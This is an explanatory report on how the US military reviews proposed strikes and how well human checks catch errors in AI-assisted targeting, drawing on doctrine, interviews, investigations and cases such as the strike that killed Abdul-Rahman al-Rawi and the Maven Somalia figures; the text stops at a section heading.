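# What records of military targeting review show about human checks on AI recommendations

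## How is a proposed strike reviewed, and where does AI come in?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how. Before the US armed forces carry out a proposed strike, intelligence analysts normally check what the target is, specialists estimate the harm to civilians, a lawyer advises and a commander decides. Since 2017 the US military has also used artificial intelligence in this work, at first to search drone footage and later to help draw up lists of targets. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). How much that requirement protects anyone depends on whether the people reviewing a strike can stop a bad proposal. Armed forces have approved strikes for decades, mostly without AI, and their records offer some evidence of whether reviewers can do this.

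Two public documents describe the American process in fair detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the targeting doctrine for all the services. Their *Target Development Standards* (2016) is a 230-page instruction on assembling the evidence for a target, which Aftergood (2016) described in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* when it became public. Both are aging, and Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the Air Force Reserve, cautions that the military may have updated some of its doctrine in versions it does not freely release (Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*). The military also restricts its detailed manual on fast-moving targets, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). The public texts therefore show how the Joint Chiefs wanted review to work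 in 2016 and 2018, which may differ from what staff do in practice.

### One building, step by step

Suppose an analyst believes a two-story building behind a fishing harbor holds naval mines. The analyst first looks for the building in the Modernized Integrated Database, a shared intelligence database, and proposes a new record if there isn't one. The record lists an identifying number, coordinates and a code for the building's function. For many records, one organization, the "responsible producer," controls the entry and decides whether to accept additions and corrections from other analysts. A wrong code can mislead everyone who later looks up the building.

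In the next step, target development, analysts build an electronic folder on what the building does for the enemy, which parts of it matter most, what would probably follow from its loss, which civilian sites are nearby and where the information came from. Before the folder goes further, the command must have an independent reviewer check it. ("Reviewer" here means anyone whose approval or advice the military seeks before a strike.) The reviewer mainly checks that the folder is complete and documented, and can send it back with an explanation.

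Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. The command sends the folder to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Under the 2016 standards, a session should cover about 20 targets, and the agencies normally have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command marks the request as expedited. Each agency can concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" or abstain. An agency abstains when it lacks the expertise or intelligence to check the folder. The agencies vote only on whether the folder describes the building correctly, and objections to bombing it can be raised only in the next step.

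A sample folder in the standards shows that an agency can record concerns and still vote to concur. The imagery agency concurs while commenting that an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic should read "Recreation Area" and that the folder lacks its section on collateral damage.

In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to skip vetting, but called this "not recommended" and warned that it could greatly increase operational risk. Their 2018 doctrine calls vetting "an optional process" that the commander starts, for targets that seem at high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs argued that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take resources from the riskiest cases. They added that the agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target." Other passages in the 2018 doctrine treat vetting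 as the usual route to approval, so commanders may have gone on using it widely. A weakness of the 2018 rule is that the commander has to suspect a mistake before ordering the check that would find it, so a building that everyone confidently mislabels may go unchecked.

Validation determines whether striking the building would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. A board usually considers the question, with a recommendation from a legal adviser. The joint force commander decides, or a senior officer acting for the commander, typically the head of operations. If they refuse, the building comes off every target list for that plan. They can also accept it with restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. At this stage the building becomes valid only for planning, and a second validation, closer to the strike, makes it valid for attack.

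Staff must also take account of the no-strike list, a register of places protected by the law of war or the force's own rules, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the harbor building were on the list, the commander would have to get it removed before authorizing a strike. The list can be incomplete, since it will not include a clinic that nobody has recognized as one.

A specialist called a weaponeer then proposes a bomb or missile, and trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast the civilian harm the strike would cause. They consider the weapon, its fuse, the nearby buildings and the people likely to be present. The sample estimate in the 2016 standards has separate figures for day, night and occasional events. The staff cannot forbid the strike, but they can suggest ways to reduce the harm. If the expected damage exceeds a threshold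 for the region, the proposal goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon dropped numerical cut-offs for civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that year that numbers alone should not settle the decision.

The legal adviser, a military lawyer, reviews the choice of target and weapon against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. The adviser has no formal veto. Article 82 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to have lawyers available "to advise military commanders." The commander makes the decision, is responsible for it, and has to weigh military matters outside the lawyer's field.

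In practice, legal advice can work much like approval. Craig Jones, a political geographer, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel, mainly about US and Israeli operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021), he reports that commanders often asked their lawyers "can we go ahead?", as though they needed permission. At one special operations headquarters in Baghdad, the lawyers and other approvers each had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other, and the commander authorized a strike once every paddle showed green. That comes close to a veto, but a lawyer still needs a reason to object. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argued that a legal review based on the same outdated classification would not have exposed the error.

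The harbor building is one of many entries on the draft list of prioritized targets that reaches the commander for final approval. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, normally after a summary briefing. Voss writes that before deciding, a commander should be able to learn from intelligence staff what the target gives the enemy, how they identified it, when they last located it if it can move, and how certain the analyst is and why. A commander who lacks these answers should press for them.

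Orders then go to the unit that will carry out the strike. Before firing, the unit needs positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that what it is aiming at is a lawful target. It must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the building is not a lawful target. For planned targets, though, the doctrine describes these last steps as confirming decisions that others have already made. Afterward, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, whether the building has lost its function and what else was damaged. They may recommend a second strike, but their findings could also prevent one.

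### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The harbor building went through deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike days, weeks or months ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24-hour cycle, and staff decide on them in minutes or hours. They find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose and approve a way to attack it, engage it and assess the result. Validation, the legal check and the damage estimate must all happen while staff are choosing and approving the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigor in both kinds of targeting, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all the steps itself, with what the Joint Chiefs call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process."

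The lawyers Jones interviewed had high confidence in the intelligence on planned targets but often acknowledged serious gaps in what they knew about dynamic ones. He also says about 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic, so most targets in that war did not get the long version of review.

### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets or actions for people to approve. The idea predates current AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, but warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise."

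Such software could be used at almost any stage of targeting the harbor building. It might merge satellite images, intercepted signals and database records into one picture, or detect objects in video, such as trucks backing up to a loading door. Some systems rank places or people by how closely they fit a pattern, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did with suspected militants in Gaza. Others propose the weapon and the unit best placed to use it. These uses put different demands on a reviewer. Software that only flags trucks gives the analyst one more piece of evidence to weigh. But if a system supplies the label, the ranking, the weapon and the unit together, the reviewer receives something close to a finished plan, and fewer people may have examined the building closely by then.

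The Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, covers most of these functions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected, and the software company Palantir took over. Defense One lists Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems and lets a commander go from identifying a target to acting on it in one program (Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, became part of the system in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps operators use the other modules and does not itself recommend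 targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance. Both accounts could be right if operators asked Claude for lists that other modules compiled. By May 2026 Anthropic could no longer supply the military, and other companies, including OpenAI, were taking over its role. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or over 340 a day.

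### What counts as real oversight

An armed force can follow every one of these steps and still stop nothing, so a better test is whether the review would probably have stopped or changed a wrong proposal. The mistake could be in the target's identity, its legal status or the number of civilians inside. A review that passes this test is real oversight, while one that would have led to approval whatever the proposal's merits is a rubber stamp.

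The approval rate, the share of all proposals that a review lets through, is easy to confuse with the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that it stops. A high approval rate does not by itself prove that a review is a rubber stamp, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves the other 980, for an approval rate of 98% and a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who rejects 20 proposals at random also approves 98%, but on average catches only 2% of the errors.

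Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 were wrong. The same 98% approval rate would be damning, because 20 rejections can catch at most 20 of the 300 errors, or just under 7%. In general, the catch rate cannot exceed the share of proposals rejected divided by the share that were wrong. An approval rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many proposals were wrong. That estimate is hard to get because undiscovered errors aren't counted.

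A review seems to need five things to catch errors: time, independent information, competence, authority to refuse and a reason to use that authority. Reviewers can make inquiries in ten working days that they could not make in 48 hours. An agency with no reporting of its own on the harbor building can only reread the analyst's folder, which is why it is supposed to abstain. In an example from Voss, competence means being able to judge whether a vehicle in a poor image is a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. The vetting agencies may have time, information and competence but still lack authority, because their "nonconcur" does not bind the commander. The commander has the authority but may see little reason to use it, especially since the 2018 doctrine warns that removing one target can make an entire list ineffective. These are hypotheses, which the records could contradict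 by showing that reviewers sometimes catch errors without one of the five or miss them with all five.

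## What records exist, and what can they show?

The best evidence on whether reviewers stop bad proposals would be a record of every proposed strike, with each reviewer's response and a later finding on whether the proposal was sound. No such record appears to be public. Researchers instead rely on interviews, one insider's study of a targeting unit, released investigations, casualty files, anonymous testimony and press statements. None of these sources was produced to measure how well review works, and each supports some conclusions much better than others.

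### Accounts from people who took part

Craig Jones's interviews about American and Israeli targeting are a main source on legal review. They began as research for his thesis, *The war lawyers*, which also draws on documents.

Interviews can reveal reasoning that nobody would write on an approval form. *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024) recounts an operation in the early 2000s that Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law branch, described to Jones. Officers wanted to kill men who were allegedly interrogating an Israeli informant, but did not know who was in the buildings next door. They asked Reisner for a yes or a no, and he replied that the decision was theirs. He then pointed out that there was no washing on the lines, which he took to mean that nobody was home, since it was summer. He had in effect approved the operation, but a form might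 have shown only that a lawyer had advised the officers.

The weakness of interviews is that people are describing their own work, sometimes years later. Lawyers told Jones that they advise and the commander decides. But when he asked ten American commanders who was responsible for a targeting operation, eight named the lawyer and two said the responsibility was joint. Doctrine supports the lawyers' account, but interviews can't show who made the decision in a given strike. Tracey Blasenheim, who reviewed Jones's book for Society and Space, admired the interview data but objected that law in the book "almost exclusively enables" violence. The book may present law this way because lawyers rarely stop strikes, or because Jones was more interested in how they help strikes go ahead.

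Jones's Lieber Institute article includes a lawyer's recollection of giving legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan, but Jones did not set out to count refusals. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from that experience without knowing how many of those operations the lawyer advised against and how many he should have advised against.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, observed targeting review firsthand after the US Navy Reserve called him up in 2007. He spent six months at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar province, western Iraq. The culture of the SEALs, the Navy's commandos, dominated the force of about 400 people. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) draws on what he saw from there of more than 200 raids, in which the force captured more than 300 people. His colleagues knew he was a researcher. He could not record conversations in classified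 offices, and he left out details of operations that remain secret, though the Navy's classification review removed nothing from his text.

Lindsay acknowledges his bias. His job was to coordinate work with local tribes and civil projects, and he often argued for fewer raids, without much success, so his article criticizes people who had turned down his advice. It also covers a single unit, which used drones only for surveillance. Most of the unit's missions were attempts to capture someone, and a captured man can protest that he is the wrong person. Commanders approving an air strike may face different pressures.

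Lindsay saw ordinary missions, including ones no investigator would have looked at, which is the study's great advantage. He recalls no obvious civilian casualty incident caused by the unit's poor handling of data, but thinks this may have been partly luck. He could also compare two legal advisers in the same post. The one in the rotation before his looked for reasons to disapprove missions, while the one he served with, a corporate lawyer in civilian life, looked for ways to approve them. Both worked for the same kind of unit under the laws of war and rules of engagement. This is good evidence that review can depend on the person doing it, although Lindsay presumably learned about the earlier adviser from others. He does not report how many missions either adviser stopped, or whether the stopped missions were bad ones.

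The unit would have struggled to supply those numbers. Its "mission tracker" spreadsheet had no field for the target's name and held little information about results. Lindsay lists questions that the headquarters could not readily answer, such as how often raids captured their intended targets. The answers were scattered across a file server that held over a million files, and about half of the files added each day were duplicates. Staff kept the records they needed for the next raid, which were poorly suited to checking how earlier raids had gone. Lindsay does not think anyone suppressed the information.

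Some participants will describe a failing only anonymously, as Israeli intelligence officers did when they spoke to journalists about Gaza. Their testimony can establish that a practice existed, especially when people who served in different places describe it in similar detail. It is much weaker evidence of how common the practice was, because readers don't know how the journalists found these witnesses or how many others declined to talk, and several witnesses may be describing the same few weeks in the same office.

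### Files that begin with a failure

Military investigations can be far more detailed than interviews. Some have become public under US freedom of information law, including the file on a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. An investigator can question everyone involved soon after the event and compare their answers with logs and messages from the time. The resulting file can show who knew what, and when, for one strike. But officials black out material they consider sensitive before release, which may include the intelligence that led someone to propose the target. Armed forces also investigate themselves, which Jones calls a conflict of interest. He believes they do look for problems, but tend to conclude that they have learned lessons even when the problems they find are serious.

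The New York Times obtained more than 1,000 US civilian casualty assessments, which its reporter Azmat Khan wrote about in 2021. The collection is valuable mainly because it is large enough for a reader to look for recurring failings. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, has examined hundreds of US assessments, including some from this collection. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), these assessments are mainly meant to evaluate reports of civilian harm and have not examined the technology used to select targets. So if an assessment doesn't mention AI, that isn't evidence that the strike was planned without it.

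Both kinds of file have a selection bias, since they exist because somebody reported or suspected that a strike had gone wrong. Suppose analysts in one armed force put forward 200 wrong proposals and reviewers stop 190, while analysts in another put forward ten and reviewers stop none. The catch rates are 95% and zero, but each force carries out ten wrong strikes. If investigators look into all of them, each archive holds ten accounts of reviewers missing an error, and someone reading only the archives could not tell the forces apart. The files are therefore useful for learning how review fails, but they can't show how often it does.

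Investigators do not look into every bad strike. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most civilian casualty incidents since September 11, 2001 had gone uninvestigated. It also quotes a participant in an operation against al-Shabaab, the Somali insurgent group, who had watched live video and knew that civilians had died. He expected to go before a board, "but nothing came of it." A strike on the wrong building is even less likely to produce a file if the building is empty, though it is just as much an error when judging how well review works.

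Near misses are even rarer in these archives. If an analyst notices a child on the screen and the commander calls off the strike, there is no casualty to assess. These are the cases that would show review working, and they survive mostly as anecdotes.

### Official statements

Militaries issue press statements quickly, but often after little investigation. After a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on April 1, 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. According to The Intercept (2019), the command admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child. They were the first civilian deaths the command had confirmed in Somalia.

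The gap between official and outside counts has stayed wide. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars counts an incident if the military has accepted responsibility, or if at least two credible sources report the harm and US forces were probably or certainly operating nearby. Its researchers use Africa Command's announcements, news reports, photographs, videos and social media, according to The Intercept (2020). The command replies that al-Shabaab circulates old or doctored footage and coerces residents into making false claims, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). This is a fair reason to check local reports carefully, but the El Buur reversal shows that an official count of zero may mean only that nobody has confirmed a death yet.

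A military's admission that it killed civilians is stronger evidence than a denial, because it has little reason to invent civilian deaths. In August 2026, in a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

Africa Command now publishes less about its strikes in Somalia. In January 2024 it still announced how many fighters a strike had killed, but by August 2026 its releases gave only a date, an organization and a distance from the nearest town, according to War on the Rocks. It also stopped publishing the civilian harm assessments it had begun in 2020. It had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by December 3, according to the Antiwar.com article *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), but it published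 no casualty estimates for them.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few meters away, died.

That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars and The Independent identified him as al-Rawi and obtained a condolence letter the Air Force's chief of staff had sent his family. If Moore's description covered the strike that killed him, the Pentagon's admission would be the first by any military that it had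 killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had been the source of the error. A spokesperson said that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," but added that the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. Airwars says the two statements appear to contradict each other. Both could be true if the strike's records have no place to note the use of AI. Investigators would then find no indication of AI even if it had been used, so the first statement would be very weak evidence that it wasn't.

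Even a clear yes would not show how the software was used. It might have picked out the car, confirmed what an analyst already believed, or played some minor part. The car may also have been the right target, and the mistake, if there was one, could have been in the damage estimate or in a failure to see Al-Rawi, a bystander, before firing. The condolence letter did not describe the circumstances, so outsiders can't tell which reviewer, if any, had a chance to save him.

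This kind of gap looks fairly easy to close. By 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, had created a standard disclosure label for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that label into the file for each strike, Central Command could answer the reporters' question. Staff would also need to record what the software proposed and what people changed, because the label alone wouldn't show whether or how anyone reviewed the output.

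*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes another case, the 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm laborers in a vehicle died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

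### Somalia before and after Maven

Comparing many strikes might make up for the missing details of each one. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars data to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The military keeps the number of strikes Maven aided secret, so the comparison covers all strikes attributed to US forces, whether or not they involved AI. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the fourth follows from them.

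| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, while strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

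The growth in strikes began before Maven arrived, although setting that growth aside might make Maven look better than it should, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives official totals of 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and quotes a complaint that the United States had tripled its strikes since 2016. Together these imply about 15 or 16 strikes in 2016, so the number had already more than doubled in 2017, when Maven could have helped only in the last month.

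The rules for US strikes in Somalia had also changed. Before 2017, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities," and his administration loosened this standard. Bot Mutiny, citing Shabibi's reporting, notes that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more. An adviser to the Somali president elected in February 2017 told a reporter that the new leader had given the Pentagon a "blank check" on where and when to strike, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Africa Command maintains that it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.

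Any of these changes could raise civilian deaths without an algorithm. Poor software could also raise them. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. But that figure may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Local reporting could also have improved between the two periods, making the later toll look worse.

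The Intercept's headline for the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events, but readers may take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is justified. The same data provide no good evidence that Maven increased harm, and they can't rule out that the toll would have been higher without it. A stronger test would compare strikes with and without Maven's help in the same months and under the same rules, but the military keeps the necessary figures secret.

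The Somalia figures are even weaker evidence about the people who approved the strikes. A proposal that reviewers had to reject under the near-certainty rule might have been acceptable a year later. Civilian deaths could therefore have risen even if reviewers followed their orders as carefully as before.

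## How much can a reviewer check in the time given?

Time is the easiest to measure of the things a reviewer needs, and people who have approved strikes say they often had very little. At the Baghdad headquarters where each approver held a paddle, the commander approved many thousands of strikes against the Islamic State. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who worked there told Jones, according to his Lieber Institute article.

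The Baghdad approvers compared each strike with set criteria. Someone who knows the criteria can see in a few seconds whether the reported facts meet them, but can't find out in that time whether those facts are true.

Liddick (2021), an Army lawyer who advised a special operations task force, describes this pace in *No Legal Objection, Per Se*. He recalls lying down shortly before 3 a.m. and waking to his pager at about 5, after the force had lost a man. About four hours later he was looking at three people on a screen, one of them perhaps a boy, while the commander asked whether he had any issues. He answered that he had no legal objection. After the strike he saw a man holding a child's limp body, and he says he will never know for certain whether the three deserved to die. He writes that many such strikes left no time for a second opinion and that he gave his answers in seconds.

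Other lawyers told Jones that pagers and phones woke them at night to make split-second decisions on limited information. Jones's *The lawyers who sign off who lives and dies in modern wars* (2021) includes lines from Liddick's essay, so the two men's writings overlap a little.

A lawyer also has to be within reach. During the Vietnam War, officers locked legal advisers out of the rooms where they chose air targets. Advisers now work around the clock at the air operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar, but they can still miss a decision because they are at the gym, in the shower or on the other side of the base. The military moved the lawyers' quarters at Al Udeid closer to the operations floor so that even a sleeping adviser would be only a few minutes away. Some commanders want a lawyer beside them at all times, while others prefer to page one when needed. Forward units may have no lawyer,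 and an adviser facing several operations at once has to choose which to attend to.

Most of this time pressure comes from dynamic targets, about which Jones's lawyers admitted knowing too little. Their admission is credible because lawyers have little reason to invent gaps in the evidence for strikes they advised on. They felt "fact happy" about planned targets, but that is weaker evidence that those targets were right.

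Jones estimates that about 85% of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State were dynamic, and Smith, an Air Force intelligence officer, gives the same figure for strikes in his history *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*. "Dynamic" covers decisions that take hours as well as those that take seconds, so the figure doesn't mean that staff rushed 85% of the strikes. The share was high partly because the enemy moved and partly because the United States was unprepared. When the Islamic State declared its caliphate in June 2014, the United States had no war plan for fighting it and no validated targets, and it ran no deliberate targeting campaign for over a year. Better preparation would probably have made some of the targeting decisions less hurried.

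### Fourteen minutes for each proposal

A reviewer can also run short of time because there are too many proposals, and software that generates targets could make this much more common. If ten reviewers divide 1,000 proposals and work for 24 hours without rest, they have 14.4 minutes for each proposal, or 7.2 minutes if they each work a 12-hour shift. A thousand is a realistic number, since US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign in Iran.

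Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and that the reviewers never refuse a right one. If they catch 20% of the errors, 80 wrong proposals pass and make up 8.2% of the 980 they approve. If they catch 80%, 20 pass and make up 2.2% of the 920 they approve. In general, where *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate:

wrong share of approved strikes = *w*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *wc*)

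If the reviewers also refuse a share *f* of the right proposals, the denominator becomes *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*). The share of approved proposals that are wrong then rises slightly, because the reviewers approve fewer right ones.

The average time available to review each proposal is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of proposals. If the number of proposals grows tenfold while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, an average of 14.4 minutes falls to about 86 seconds.

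| Proposals | Time for each | Catch rate | Wrong proposals approved | Wrong share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 80% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 20% | 800 | 8.2% |

If reviewers catch the same share of wrong proposals, ten times as many proposals lead to ten times as many wrong strikes. But with a tenth of the time for each proposal, they will probably catch a smaller share. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 20% as proposals rose tenfold, wrong strikes would rise fortyfold, from 20 to 800. These percentages are only illustrations, because no public record shows how the catch rate changes with the length of a review. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza, so the 86 seconds are not extreme.

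If every reviewer must approve every proposal, as in Baghdad, adding reviewers doesn't give any of them more time per proposal. Ten reviewers who each had to look at all 1,000 proposals would again have 86 seconds for each one. They might still do better than a single reviewer with 86 seconds if they noticed different things.

The reviewers could instead still spend 14.4 minutes on each proposal they examine, but examine only 1,000 of the 10,000 and approve the rest unchecked. If they chose the 1,000 at random and caught 80% of the errors in them, they would stop 80 wrong proposals. If they looked quickly at all 10,000 and caught 20% of the errors, they would stop 200. Examining only a tenth would therefore stop more wrong proposals only if that tenth contained more than a quarter of the errors, so the reviewers would need a fairly good idea of where the errors were.

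Targeting staffs have sometimes had more time than this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a 25-person cell developed more than 3,000 dynamic targets in three weeks, according to Smith. If its members worked 12-hour shifts every day, they had about two person-hours to build and check the case for each target.

Urgency seems to explain why approval in Baghdad could take seconds better than the number of strikes does. The United States and its allies carried out 16,806 strikes on the Islamic State in 857 days (Lippert, in *Precision-Guided Diminishing Returns*), about 20 a day. Ten reviewers working without rest would have had about 12 hours for each strike. This calculation leaves out proposals that reviewers refused, and strikes must often have come in bunches.

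If reviewers have to rush through a long list of buildings produced by software, the commander can normally slow the strikes or find more reviewers, because a building will usually still be there tomorrow. Lieutenant General Charles Brown, who took over the air war against the Islamic State in 2015, wanted colonels to be able to approve strikes so that forces could respond faster, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021). Delegating approval shares the work among more people but removes a check by someone more senior.

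### What fits into seconds, minutes and hours

In seconds, a reviewer can compare the reported facts with the rules, or notice something on a screen, as Reisner noticed there was no washing on the lines. A reviewer can also check coordinates against the no-strike list, if the list is at hand and someone thinks to check.

On October 3, 2015, the crew of a US gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, believing it to be an insurgent-held building about 400 meters away. The charity had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM). The Washington Times (2016) reported that they had taken off in a hurry before obtaining it. Immediately before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where officers knew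 that the site was on the list. Nobody there realized the mistake in time, and the gunship fired 211 shells over 29 minutes, according to the news site KSL. Because of months of earlier preparation, the officers could have checked the coordinates against the list in a few seconds, and a computer could have done it automatically.

Software can estimate a bomb's damage within minutes, but an estimate made that quickly may be inadequate. On April 7, 2003, American intelligence indicated that Saddam Hussein was meeting people at a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad. A bomber destroyed the house 45 minutes later and killed about 18 civilians, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war that year. The flight took about 12 of those minutes, which left staff about 33 to interpret the tip, plan the attack and get approval. A Defense Department official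 told the group that the damage estimate was inadequate because time was short.

A better estimate might have led the planners to use something smaller than four 2,000-pound bombs, but it would not have told them whether Hussein was in the house. For that, they reportedly had the position of a satellite phone, accurate only to within 100 meters, and a human source who turned out to be wrong. Another hour would have helped only if someone had used it to test that information.

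If staff have hours, they can watch a place to see who comes and goes. US and NATO forces in Afghanistan did this for hours or days before planned strikes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008). When troops were under attack, one of the only checks on civilian presence was a damage estimate by the controller directing the aircraft from the ground, often under fire.

Some checks take days or months. The DoD Inspector General (2021), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, called the ten days of vetting unrealistic for some dynamic targets and even for some deliberate ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the coalition spent about nine months on surveillance and target development before the offensives to retake Mosul in Iraq and Raqqa in Syria.

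The Inspector General also found that Central Command and the forces under it had followed the required targeting procedures for strikes in support of conventional forces from June 2015 to November 2019. The finding is reassuring about compliance, but it is little evidence of whether reviewers had enough time, because a strike could follow the procedures without any vetting.

### What waiting costs

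Commanders have good reasons to want speed. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, told a conference of lawyers that he was "obsessed with closing kill chains as quickly as possible" within moral, ethical and legal bounds (Deptula (2023), in *Remarks for National Security Law Conference*). A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Brown argued that the faster the Islamic State fell, the sooner civilians could return to peaceful lives, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. Liddick feared that teammates could die if he waited too long and that an innocent person could die if he answered too soon.

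The invented example gives a rough way to compare the harm from delay with the harm from wrong strikes. Suppose a longer check raises the catch rate from 20% to 80%, stopping 60 more wrong strikes in every 1,000 proposals. The longer check is worth the wait unless the 1,000 delays do as much harm as 60 wrong strikes, or about one wrong strike for every 17 delays. Delay could easily be that harmful when soldiers are pinned down in an ambush, but almost never when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years.

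The argument about troops under fire is persuasive, but it covers fewer strikes than the phrase "troops in contact" suggests. American and British planners told Human Rights Watch that troops who met insurgents unexpectedly would usually have orders to withdraw without an air strike if civilians were at risk, and that strikes were mostly for troops who could not get away. The group found exceptions, including strikes on insurgents whom troops were pursuing. Other battles began with an unexpected attack but lasted for hours or days. The fighting in Chora district in June 2007 lasted about three days, so commanders had time to check more than they could have in the first minutes.

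### Do hurried strikes kill more civilians?

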